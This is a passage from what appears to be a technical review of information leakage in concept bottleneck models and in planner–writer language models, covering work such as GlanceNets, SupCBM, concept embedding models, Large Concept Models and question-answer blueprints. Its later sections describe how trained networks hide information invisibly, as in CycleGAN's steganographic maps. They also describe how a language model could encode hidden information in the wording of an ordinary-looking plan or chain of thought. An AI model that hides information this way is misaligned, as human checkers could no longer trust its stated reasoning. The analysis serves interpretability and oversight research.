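| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The soft joint model with λ = 0.01 shows most clearly why leakage should be removed. It identified 82% of the birds but got its full list of concepts right for only one picture in a thousand. The autoregressive model was within a point of the best soft model in species accuracy and slightly ahead of it on the hospital score. So when the list of concepts is complete, removing leakage seems to reduce accuracy very little.

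The bird comparison is not quite fair, because the soft models had a linear f and trained for 60 passes through the data, while the hard ones had a small neural network for f and trained for 150 or 200. On the hospital data, where the models used the same kind of f and, apart from the autoregressive predictor, much the same g, the advantage was half a point. The autoregressive model also took about seven times as long per training pass on that data.

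Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so an autoregressive predictor can often work out the species from a few attributes and fill in the rest. A reader could mistake these inferences for observations, although they aren't leakage by the definitions used here, because the true labels are just as strongly related to each other.

Almudévar and colleagues also measured autoregressive models. On the robot-arm pictures, the units before the hard step leaked 28.2%, almost the same as in an ordinary concept model. Those values don't reach f, so they don't affect its decision directly, but because they leak, a person should look at the hard concepts rather than the scores behind them.

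### A bypass with a switch

The other reason Havasi and colleagues found for the weakness of hard models is an incomplete concept set. For this case they added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that g predicts alongside the concepts and that f also reads. To test this, they trained models with only some of the concepts, using 20 such units for the hospital data and 100 for the birds.

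With the side channel on, the hard model was as accurate as a soft joint model with the same incomplete list of concepts. When a user switches the side channel off, a second small network predicts the unnamed units from the named concepts alone, so f gets information about the input only through those concepts. In this mode, the model was as accurate as a hard model without a side channel. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel carries exactly the information that soft models leak.

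So the information has moved to the side channel, where it no longer distorts the concepts. But the side channel can be large enough to carry the whole answer. A hundred yes-or-no units can hold up to 100 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8.

Because the side channel can be switched off, researchers can estimate how much the model depends on it. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about the output that the concepts supply. A score of 1 means the list of concepts is complete. They estimate the score by comparing the model's predictions with the side channel on and off.

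### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar data. In their version of the odd-or-even experiment, they train g only on images of 4s and 5s, then give it all the other digits. They argue that more concept labels can't fix this and may make it worse. If being a 4 is statistically related to other properties of the image, then the better a unit matches "is a 4", the more information about those properties it passes to f.

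A GlanceNet has named and unnamed units, and f reads only the named ones. Another network is trained to rebuild the image from both kinds. The unnamed units can therefore hold information that isn't about the concepts, without creating a bypass. Training also encourages each named unit to depend on a single real property and to rise or fall steadily with it.

The model then gives no answer for a new input if the input's concept values are too far from those typical of every known class, or if the rebuilt image is too different from the original. The developers set the limits so that 95% of the training examples pass.

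Marconato and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even test, measuring leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary concept model, about 2% for the GlanceNet and around 30% for the GlanceNet without the check. In another test, the models had to classify simple shapes by position after learning only from shapes in almost the same place. Leakage was 80% for an ordinary concept model, 98% for a GlanceNet without the check and negligible for a GlanceNet with it.

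These figures depend on how one counts refusals. The GlanceNet refused about 85% of the digits, and Marconato and colleagues gave each refused image a random answer. If the remaining 15% leaked at the old rate of 30%, the total would still fall to 4.5%, so most of the improvement comes from not answering. Refusing is sensible for an unfamiliar image, but it doesn't help with the job applications, where men and women who play sports are both familiar inputs. For those, the protection comes from training the named units, which did nothing to reduce leakage in either test.

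GlanceNets were about as accurate as ordinary concept models on familiar data in 14 of 15 comparisons, and their named units matched the real properties better in 13. The limits make them refuse about one in twenty ordinary inputs. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) lists the number of concept labels they need as one of their two main downsides.

### Fixing which concepts count

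Rounding doesn't prevent leakage if the concepts themselves cause it. Mahinpei and colleagues had shown that a hundred meaningless yes-or-no concepts can predict much better than chance whether a number is odd or even. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* and conclude that f should not be free to learn its own use for each concept.

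In SupCBM, GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as a bird's beak, and six possible descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". A fixed table of zeros and ones records which descriptions belong to which class. The score for a class is the sum of the probabilities of its descriptions, and f computes nothing else. During training, each image is labeled with the two best-fitting descriptions of each part, chosen only from the list for its own class.

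This blocks a learned code in f. If cats and dogs had the same descriptions in the table, they would always get the same score, whatever g did with "fur" and "tail". Sun, Yuan and colleagues go through the possible overlaps between two classes and show that only the descriptions the classes don't share can separate them. From this they conclude that the design eliminates leakage through soft probabilities.

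That conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument is about how the model uses the scores, not what they contain. Training forces g to report only descriptions from the list of the image's true class. If GPT-4 left "hooked beak" off the list for gulls, g learns not to report one for a gull, even when the picture shows one. The class error also trains g directly. The easiest solution may be for g to recognise the species first and then raise the score of every description on that species' list. A score for "hooked beak" would then partly indicate that the bird belongs to one of the species with that description on its list, much like the "overpriced" unit in the Yelp classifier.

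The accuracy results fit this suspicion:

| Model | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 86.41% | 88.80% | 70.10% | 84.07% |
| SupCBM | 85.98% | 89.22% | 70.11% | 83.28% |

Short lists of shapes, colours and sizes probably don't contain everything a network can use to classify skin lesions. Almudévar and colleagues' reasoning implies that a real bottleneck with an incomplete list should reduce accuracy, but this one reduced it by less than a point.

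Sun, Yuan and colleagues tested for leakage by removing the most important concepts and measuring how fast accuracy fell. They reasoned that a leaky model spreads its information over many units, so its accuracy should fall slowly. A model with random concepts still classified about 90% of flowers correctly after losing the most important tenth of its concepts, while SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest of all the models. This is decent evidence that SupCBM relies on a few concepts per class, but not that those concepts mean what their names suggest.

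### Is a strict bottleneck too weak for real tasks?

The robot-arm model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9% under the strict penalty, which raises doubts about whether anyone would want to use it. People who favour removing leakage usually answer that the concept list needs more entries. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score rose to 1 on both datasets as they added concepts back. If a model relies heavily on its side channel, its concept list is missing something, and a developer can examine the unnamed units to find out what. If one of those units matches a concept that people can name, the developer can add that concept to the list.

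Extending the concept list works best when a complete list already exists. The hospital's early-warning score is the ideal case because it is a sum of points for listed symptoms. Few people could write such a list for what makes an application or an essay good. Each new concept also needs labels and, in a soft model, adds another distance that f can use. Extending the list without rounding or a penalty could therefore increase leakage.

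Where the list of concepts can't be completed, the answer is to accept lower accuracy for decisions that someone has to check. This seems right for the job applications. An employer who cared only about accuracy could use an ordinary network without concepts. The concepts are there so that a recruiter can check the decision, and the recruiter can't check accuracy that comes from hiding gender in "sports". Havasi and colleagues' switch allows a different choice for each use. They recommend leaving the side channel on where accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough, and off where the operator must know every concept behind the prediction.

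Almudévar and colleagues themselves think it unrealistic that a finite list of understandable concepts could fully describe an arbitrarily complex task. For future work, they suggest adding a unit for task-relevant information that the list leaves out, so that the named units can stay minimal. A recruiter could then take "sports: yes" at face value, but the extra unit would be another bypass, through which the applicant's gender could still reach the output.

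## The case for tolerating leakage

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to remove it all. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but he thinks that some of it is harmless and that accurate concept models usually need it to carry information that their concepts leave out.

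### Why a clean layer loses accuracy

The argument starts from incomplete concept lists. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks "scales" and each unit holds only its own concept. In the restaurant example, suppose again that managers also answer complaints about noise, and that half of all reviews complain about the food, half about the service and half about noise, independently. A quarter of reviews then complain about neither food nor service, and half of those need an answer because they complain about noise. A clean model with units only for food and service can't identify which ones, so it gets at least one in eight of all reviews wrong. I(Y; X | C) is 0.25 bits, whereas it would be zero for a complete list.

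Espinosa Zarlenga thinks most real concept lists are incomplete. Labelling every example with many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to foresee every concept a later task will need. Other researchers have used language models to write the lists, but the resulting concept models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He also assumes, citing user studies, that people strongly dislike giving up accuracy, even for a more interpretable model. If so, a practical concept model has to give the output predictor f some access to the missing information.

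Missing concepts reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on photographs of birds and other animals after removing most of the concepts from each list. The concept embedding model in the table is a leaky design.

| Model | Birds (22 of 112 concepts) | Animals (9 of 85 concepts) |
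|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard concept model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The animal results fit the argument well. A linear f would reach only 76.2% even with perfect concept predictions, and the leaky model does much better.

The bird results fit less well. The true values of the 22 concepts would allow 84.9% accuracy, far more than any of the models achieved. Most of the hard model's errors therefore come from predicting the concepts wrongly, and a perfect concept predictor would raise its accuracy by 37 points without any leakage. Such a predictor may be hard to build. Marcou and colleagues also tried a clean model that accounts for how the concepts depend on each other, and it reached only 49.0%. Mistakes probably also do more harm when the list is short,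 because fewer other concepts can make up for a wrong one. With all 112 concepts, the hard model identified 69.6% of the birds.

Leakage can also come from an f that is too simple for the task. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete lists in 14 of 15 kinds of model, which supports Espinosa Zarlenga. But they also found more in 7 of 9 kinds when f was too simple, for example when it was linear and the task was not. In those cases a developer could use a more flexible f instead of accepting the leakage.

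### Two leaky designs

A hybrid model adds unnamed units beside the concept units, which gives it a partial bypass. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to attach the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. Their model computes two embeddings for each concept: ĉᵢ⁺ for "yes" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "no". It also computes the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and f receives a mixture of the two embeddings:

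ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

Suppose the model gives "complains about the service" a probability of 0.1, but a manager knows the review does complain. The manager sets p̂ᵢ to 1, so f receives only the "yes" embedding. That embedding still depends on the review, so f can receive different numbers for two reviews with the same corrected label. In an ordinary soft model, the correction would overwrite the score and any extra information in it.

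The embeddings hold more information than their labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the embeddings for "has white wings" lay close together for birds of the same type. They present this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts. Under this report's definitions, it is leakage, because many species have white wings and the label alone doesn't distinguish them.

In their experiments, both designs were about as accurate as networks without concepts, or more accurate. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts and 256 classes, the concept embedding model beat the network without concepts by about 5 points. Correcting concepts had little effect on the accuracy of the hybrid models. It helped the concept embedding model much more, partly because of a training step called RandInt, which sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 25% so that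 f learns to use corrected concepts.

### When leakage counts as benign

Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes, and Rᵢ, a residual that the correction leaves alone. R stands for all the residuals together. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the concept unit, and all the concepts share the unnamed units as their residual. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, in which the subscript −i means "every concept except i":

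- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds all the information about the right answer that the input contains and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The editable part of concept i adds about as much to the rest of the layer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the restaurant model, a residual that records only noise complaints is sufficient, because it supplies the missing 0.25 bits. A residual that also recorded service complaints would be sufficient too, but the service unit would then add no information to the rest of the layer, so localisation would fail. The function f could get its information about the service from the residual and ignore the unit that the manager edits.

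The localisation formula is a rough test because only its left side is conditioned on the residual. If you already know the food label, the true service label adds 0.16 bits about the answer. If you also know the ideal noise-only residual, the service unit adds 0.25 bits, because it settles the answer for every review that complains about neither food nor noise. The two sides therefore differ, even though the condition should allow this kind of model.

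Both conditions concern what the layer contains, and f may still use it badly. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a hybrid model can have benign leakage and still hardly respond to corrections. He therefore treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that the conditions don't rule out corrections that make the output worse.

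### Training with the concepts corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another term to the training objective, with a weight λ_int:

L_int = E[ℓ(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the layer after an intervention has set every concept to its true value, ℓ is the output error, and E is the average over the training examples. The concept predictor g first processes the input. The true labels then replace the predicted concepts while the residual stays the same, and f predicts the output from the labels and the residual. Training adjusts f and g to make this prediction more accurate. The extra step increased the training time of a concept embedding model by only 10%. In a model with no residual, L_int is the error that f minimises in independent training.

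A short proof connects L_int with sufficiency. It assumes that corrections leave the residual alone, that ℓ is −ln p for the correct answer, and that f is flexible enough to give the correct probabilities. The lowest average error that f can reach is then the uncertainty that remains once it has the true concepts and the residual:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so g can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C). Because g computes the residual from the input, I(Y; R | C) can't exceed I(Y; X | C). The residual is sufficient when the two are equal.

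The proof doesn't cover localisation. In the restaurant model, a residual that records food, service and noise complaints can bring L_int to zero, and so can one that records noise alone. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training favours the noise-only residual because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple solution when several would fit the data. With L_int, the true service label always arrives at the same unit, so f can learn to read it there, and g only has to put the missing information in the residual. Keeping a second copy of the service information in the residual would be extra work, so training should avoid it.

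He presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In one experiment, he chose 22 units near the end of an ordinary network and trained the network with L_int, setting those units to the true values of 22 bird concepts. Although he never trained the units to predict the concepts, they learned to do so with an average AUC of about 81%, and setting them by hand improved the species predictions. So L_int can draw information about a concept into a chosen unit. The experiment does not show that the rest of the network lacks the same information, which matters just as much for localisation.

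A second copy may sometimes be the simpler solution. A network that recognises a species has probably already encoded many of the species' features together, so passing them all to f might be simpler than separating the listed concepts from the rest.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main test uses the bird photographs, whose 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the groups, which left 22 concepts. He compared a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units against an independently trained model, his non-leaky baseline. For the hybrid, he set λ_int to 5, the value that made corrections work best on separate validation images.

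The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly and the clean model 47.61%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy, but only when he trained it with L_int. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the clean model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have been using information from outside the list. Espinosa Zarlenga reports similar effects of L_int on four other image tasks, including one with 717 kinds of scene.

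He then asked whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the clean model. In both models f is linear, so each species has one weight for every unit. For each species, he took the five units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many the two models had in common:

| Models compared | Average overlap out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the clean model | 4.45 |
| Clean model and hybrid with L_int | 4.31 |
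| Clean model and hybrid without L_int | 2.01 |

Five units chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would have an expected overlap of only about 0.05. An overlap of 4.31 is therefore good evidence that L_int leads f to give the named concepts large weights, and to favour the same concepts for each species as the clean model does. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the clean model interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid.

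The five largest weights may account for only a small part of the decision. If every unit had a value of 1, five weights of 1 would add 5 to a species' score, while 500 weights of 0.05 would add 25. Weight sizes are also hard to compare between concept units and unnamed units. A concept unit stays between 0 and 1, but an unnamed unit has no such limit, so it can have a large effect through a small weight.

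The unnamed units appear to contribute a great deal to the hybrid's accuracy. On at least a quarter of the test pictures, the hybrid named the right species and the clean model did not, even though the hybrid predicted the concepts no better. Someone who read only the 22 concepts often couldn't tell why the hybrid chose its species.

### Is a partial explanation enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not. But an incomplete list only means that the concepts can't fully account for the right answer. A person checking the model wants to account for the answer it gave, and a clean model with hard concepts allows this however short its list is. Suppose the restaurant model has only food and service units and gives the wrong answer for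 a review about noise. The manager can see from the layer that both concepts were "no" and that the model therefore ignored the review, which fully explains how f reached its answer.

His other reply is that "partial explanations are useful explanations". Experts often explain their judgements only in part, and he thinks a clean model could at best give the same partial explanation with much lower accuracy. This is convincing for many purposes. A birdwatcher who wants the likely species and a few features to check is better off with the hybrid. So is a radiologist who wants to improve a model's prediction by telling it that an x-ray shows bone spurs.

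The case for tolerating leakage doesn't satisfy someone who wants to know everything that drove the output. A recruiter can learn from a partial explanation that playing a sport helped an applicant, but not that nothing else did. Gender could still affect the output through the unnamed units, and sufficiency can even require this. An employer might train the model on past ratings that favoured men. If gender helps predict those ratings beyond what the listed concepts reveal, the unnamed units must carry that information for the leakage to count as benign. A model without leakage could pass on gender only if the listed concepts themselves were proxies for it.

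Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim to have answered this objection. His conference slides, *Position* (2026), list three complaints about leakage: it spoils interventions, makes models less interpretable, and can lead to shortcuts or to violations of privacy and fairness. He says he doubts the first two. In the paper he calls the safety concerns legitimate but sets them aside because neural networks of every kind learn shortcuts. That is true, but a strict concept layer can block some shortcuts that other networks would use, and adding a residual removes that protection.

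A partial explanation would be more useful if people could see how much it left out. When f is linear, the score for each answer is a sum of contributions from the units, so a developer could show, for every case, how much the named concepts and the unnamed units each moved the score away from its average. A recruiter who saw that the unnamed units had determined a rating would at least know that the concepts didn't explain it.

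All these experiments used images or simple artificial data. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the case for benign leakage is strongest for concept models built on large pretrained networks, whose internal states contain far more than any list of concepts. He also compares benign leakage to steering in language models, where researchers change one understandable feature and try to leave the model's other abilities intact. But he did not test L_int on text. His bird model has 22 concepts to help it make a single choice among 200 species. A language model like the four-concept news model depends far more on its unnamed units.

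## Whether a plan for a whole text is all the writer reads

A person can rely on a plan only if it meets both the no-bypass and label-only conditions. The first is harder to meet for texts than for classifications. Suppose the planner that handles customers' emails gives the writer only "apology, refund, closing". A usable reply also needs the customer's name, order number and refund amount. Unless the plan includes these details, the writer has to take them from the customer's email or make them up. Several of the best-documented planners let the writer see the input.

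### A plan made of numbers

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) describe a system from Meta that predicts whole sentences instead of tokens. An encoder called SONAR turns each input sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The planner takes the vectors of all the sentences so far and predicts the next one, which a decoder turns into words. The encoder and decoder stay frozen while the planner is trained. Barrault and colleagues call each vector a "concept", although it has no name and stands for a full sentence.

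The decoder receives the predicted vector and the words it has already written for that sentence, but never the input, so the no-bypass condition holds for each sentence. Decoders for other languages can use the same vectors without rerunning the planner.

The design needs no bypass because its plan is so detailed. SONAR's training included translating sentences and repairing damaged ones from the vector alone, so each vector has to hold nearly everything in its sentence, not just the topic. A person can read such a plan only by decoding it, which produces the text itself.

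The numbers in the vector have no labels, so the label-only condition barely applies. The closest thing to a label is the decoded sentence, which can miss part of what the vector holds. Barrault and colleagues decoded predicted vectors, encoded the resulting sentences again, and measured how far both versions were from the vector of the true next sentence. With their simplest planner, on short stories, the distance was 0.177 before decoding and 0.237 after, so the vector had changed. They think this planner averages the vectors of several plausible sentences, and that the average may not match any real sentence. Later vectors depend on the earlier predicted ones, not on the decoded text, so information lost in decoding could still influence later sentences without appearing in the text. Their better planners showed little or no such gap on the same stories. This is encouraging, but decoding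 could still have changed those vectors, because two vectors can be equally far from a third and still differ.

The system also has no plan for the whole text, because it determines each sentence only after the one before. Barrault and colleagues suggest adding a higher level that describes a paragraph or short section.

Later work has extended the approach. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, map images and video into the SONAR space. *SONAR-LLM* replaces Meta's training method with one based on the likelihood of the text, which may matter for leakage. The original planner learned to match the vector of the true next sentence, a target fixed in advance. A planner trained on the likelihood of the text is rewarded for any change to the vector that helps the decoder, much as in joint training.

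### A code for every sentence

In *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024) use a far smaller plan. They converted the sentences of 285,310 Wikipedia articles into vectors and used the vectors to sort the sentences into 1,024 groups by similarity. The plan for each sentence is a single group number, which takes 10 bits. A planner predicts this number from the earlier sentences. The writer, a small language model, receives it as an extra signal in its last few layers.

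The writer predicts each word from

p(xᵢ | â₁, t₁, …, âⱼ₋₁, tⱼ₋₁, âⱼ, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the t's are the earlier sentences, the â's are the predicted codes, and the x's are the words of the current sentence j. So the writer has all the text that the planner had, and the predicted code can't tell it anything new in the sense of mutual information. The code helps because a separate network has already worked out something that the writer would otherwise have to work out for itself.

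A code for the coming sentence doesn't help the writer very much. Cornille and colleagues report perplexity, whose base-2 logarithm is the average uncertainty about the next token in bits. With GPT-2 as the writer, perplexity was 26.69 when the code was always the same, 25.55 with predicted codes, and 23.92 with the true code. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that means about 94.8, 93.5 and 91.6 bits of uncertainty, so the predicted code removes about 1.3 bits out of 95. The earlier text, the words already written and chance determine nearly everything else.

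The writer's sentences also usually don't match the plan, so someone who relied on the plan would be wrong about most of them. The writer produced a sentence from the planned group in only about 20% of cases, or about 40% if it was trained on true codes. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because the writer also sees the earlier text and could produce a sentence from the planned group without using the code. Training on true codes made the writer follow the plan more often but raised its perplexity on real text to 26.94, slightly worse than with the constant code.

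The codes have no names either. Cornille and colleagues read sentences from the ten largest groups and described what they had in common. Some groups have a clear role in an article, such as describing a person's origin, education or career. Another contains sentences about Italian people and places, which reflects topic more than structure. Perplexity kept improving as they increased the number of codes to 8,192, so a developer who cares mainly about prediction has a reason to make the plan larger and its categories finer.

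Newer research still uses discrete plans for the same reason. ConceptLM, the model in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), beat its baseline by a growing margin as the training texts grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. This suggests that planning helps with long texts, but prediction error doesn't measure how closely the words follow the plan.

### Plans in words

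A written plan is much easier to check. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to write a list of names, dates and numbers before each summary. For a review of a Disney film, the list is "Frozen | Disney" for the first sentence and "Princess Anna | Kristoff | Snow Queen Elsa" for the second. The summary also includes two facts that aren't in the list, that the film is about embracing your true nature and that the sisters are estranged. The model has to take these from the review, which it receives along with the plan.

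The list still affects the text. When Narayan and colleagues deleted names from the list that did not occur in the source document, people judged the summaries to be more faithful to the document. But nothing forces the writer to stay within the list. Narayan and colleagues hoped that it would, because every list in the training data came from the summary it was paired with.

A richer plan, the blueprint, consists of questions and answers. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) considered giving the writer only the blueprint, but decided against it because the blueprint might not capture all the required information. This happens in their own example, a blueprint about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car. Its four questions cover who built the car in 1969 and 1970, when another firm built it, when a new generation came out, and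 what the name was revived as. The summary also includes the fact that Ford designed and built the revived car, which is in none of the answers. Blueprints omit such details by design, because an automatic filter keeps at most one question for each statement in the summary and discards overlapping questions. Models trained on these examples therefore learn to add information that is not in the plan.

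Narayan and colleagues measured how well a summary answers the questions in its own blueprint, on a scale from 0 to 100. The writer read the source documents in all three designs.

| Design | Answers to web searches | Wikipedia introductions | TV episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blueprint, then the whole summary | 69.5 | 82.9 | 54.5 |
| Blueprint and text, one sentence at a time | 69.4 | 80.4 | 70.8 |
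| Answers only, then the summary | 52.0 | 62.1 | 21.2 |

In the last design, the model writes the answers and the summary, and generates the matching questions in a separate run. A user who reads the complete blueprint therefore sees questions that the model did not have when it wrote the summary.

Narayan and colleagues describe blueprints as "a comprehensive explanation for model predictions", on the grounds that a wrong plan leads to a wrong summary. This shows that the plan affects the summary, but it doesn't rule out other influences. A high score also shows only that the plan's content reached the text. Ruling out a bypass would require showing that everything the text took from the source was also in the plan. The blueprint is still useful for control, and *Text-Blueprint* (2023) lets people edit it in a web application to make a summary shorter or more accurate.

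All these writers also read their own earlier words. This doesn't bypass the plan if the writer never reads the input and the person checking has the plan for everything written so far, because the earlier words then come only from the plan and chance. If the person checks only the plan for the current sentence, the earlier sentences are a second source of information. In an ordinary language model, the prompt and the reply are one continuous text, so a writer that reads its earlier words also reads the prompt.

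### A map that hid a photograph

Closing the bypass can push the missing information into the plan itself. The best-known precedent is *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which applied CycleGAN, a method for converting between two kinds of picture, to aerial photographs and street maps. One network, F, turned a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turned the map back into a photograph. Training required the maps to look like real maps and penalised the difference between G(F(x)) and x.

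Here F corresponds to the planner, the map to the plan and G to the writer. G receives only the map, so no information can bypass it. A street map leaves out roof colours and tree positions. Many different photographs fit the same map, so G could not rebuild the original from a map with no hidden information.

G reconstructed details of the photograph that were not visible in the map. In one case, the photograph showed black dots on a white roof, the map was plain grey at that spot, and the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint pattern across areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, or saving the map as a JPEG file, ruined the reconstruction, so most of the detail was in variations too small to see.

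Nobody designed this code. It arose because the training objective rewarded F for preserving the detail and G for recovering it. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. A leaky concept model with joint training also combines an incomplete plan with two networks that learn together. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a channel to the map to carry the detail openly, but had not tested it. In a later experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, adding a spare unit for a similar purpose reduced leakage only slightly.

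The precedent applies best to numerical plans whose planner and writer are trained together. Meta's sentence planner produces numerical plans, but its decoder is frozen and can't learn to use extra information hidden in them. Written plans have no decimal places to hide information in, so how much they can hold in other ways is worth measuring.

### Counting the room in a plan

A plan that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits, whatever code the planner and writer share.

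| Plan | Number of possible plans | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 codes | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 yes-or-no concepts | 2²⁰ | 20 |
| 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000²⁰ | 312 |
| 32 concepts out of 33,000, in any order | 33,000! / (32! × 32,968!) | 363 |
| 64 codes, each one of 8,192 | 8,192⁶⁴ | 832 |

The figure for words is a maximum, because most strings of 20 words are nonsense. OLMo 1B, the larger of Cornille and colleagues' two writers, had a perplexity of 11.81 on Wikipedia with a constant code, or about 3.6 bits per token. An ordinary sentence of 20 tokens therefore takes about 71 bits. Twenty yes-or-no concepts carry at most 20 bits, far too few to determine it. A choice of 32 concepts from a list of 33,000, about the length of Steerling-8B's list, can carry enough information for five such sentences, or for any string of 20 words.

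The last row is a version of Meta's planner that replaces each sentence vector with 64 codes, which can hold 832 bits in total. Sentences decoded from these codes initially matched the originals only about 70% as well as sentences decoded from the full vectors. Stories by the two planners that used codes were also less coherent, scoring 0.70 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.97 for the same architecture with continuous vectors and 0.98 for an ordinary language model of similar size. The bit count is an upper limit on the information a plan can carry, and a real planner may use that capacity inefficiently.

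Blueprints are also long. For the TV episodes, the average blueprint has about 470 words, nearly four times as many as the average summary, which has 127.

What matters for leakage is how much of this room is invisible to a reader. Let P be the exact plan and M what a careful reader takes it to mean. Since P determines M, the uncertainty about the plan divides into two parts:

H(P) = H(M) + H(P | M)

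The second part, H(P | M), is the uncertainty about the plan's wording once its meaning is known. It limits how much information about the input X the reader can miss, so I(P; X | M) ≤ H(P | M). The choice between "apology" and "regrets" in the earlier example is one such bit. If a plan has ten headings, each with two equally natural wordings, the choice of wordings can carry up to 10 bits, enough to sort customers into 1,024 groups without changing the plan's meaning.

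A discrete plan limits how much information can be hidden in it but doesn't always prevent hiding. If the planner has to choose from a fixed menu with exactly one wording for each meaning, the limit is zero, although the planner can still choose a false item because it helps the writer, as can happen with hard concepts. At the other extreme, when the plan is free text, a language model can in principle hide information in the wording of ordinary-looking text.

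A short menu, however, has no place for the order number. One compromise would be to add blanks for names, dates and amounts to the fixed headings, and have an ordinary program fill them in from the customer's email. The writer would get the details it needs, and the planner would have little freedom in how to express them. This seems practical for routine letters, but less so for essays, where the details are most of the content.

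### Answering from the text alone

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can do without the bypass when the plan is free text. Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Normally the question stays in the model's input while it answers, so the model can ignore its reasoning. Viteri and colleagues instead have the model read the question, write 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, and then answer from the reasoning alone.

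For each question, the training reward is

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the marks stand for the same model before training and the reasoning it wrote. A separate penalty discourages the model from writing very differently from the way it wrote before. The table compares the result with a model that had similar training but could still see the question.

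| Task | Before training | Question visible | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Simpler maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The average loss is 3.6 points, but most of it comes from MMLU, where the loss is 13 points. On the school maths problems, the model that saw only its reasoning reached 62.2% with a slightly different training recipe, so the missing question may not explain that gap. A strict bottleneck reduces accuracy much less on tasks like these than it did in Almudévar and colleagues' robot-arm test. Unlike a fixed list, free text can include whatever the question requires.

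Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting or replacing parts of it. On the science questions, the model that wasn't given the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the model that was. The difference was 11 points on the simpler maths problems and about 5 or less on the remaining tasks. On the sums, both models lost about half their correct answers when a fifth of the characters were randomly changed. A model can therefore have a bypass without using it much.

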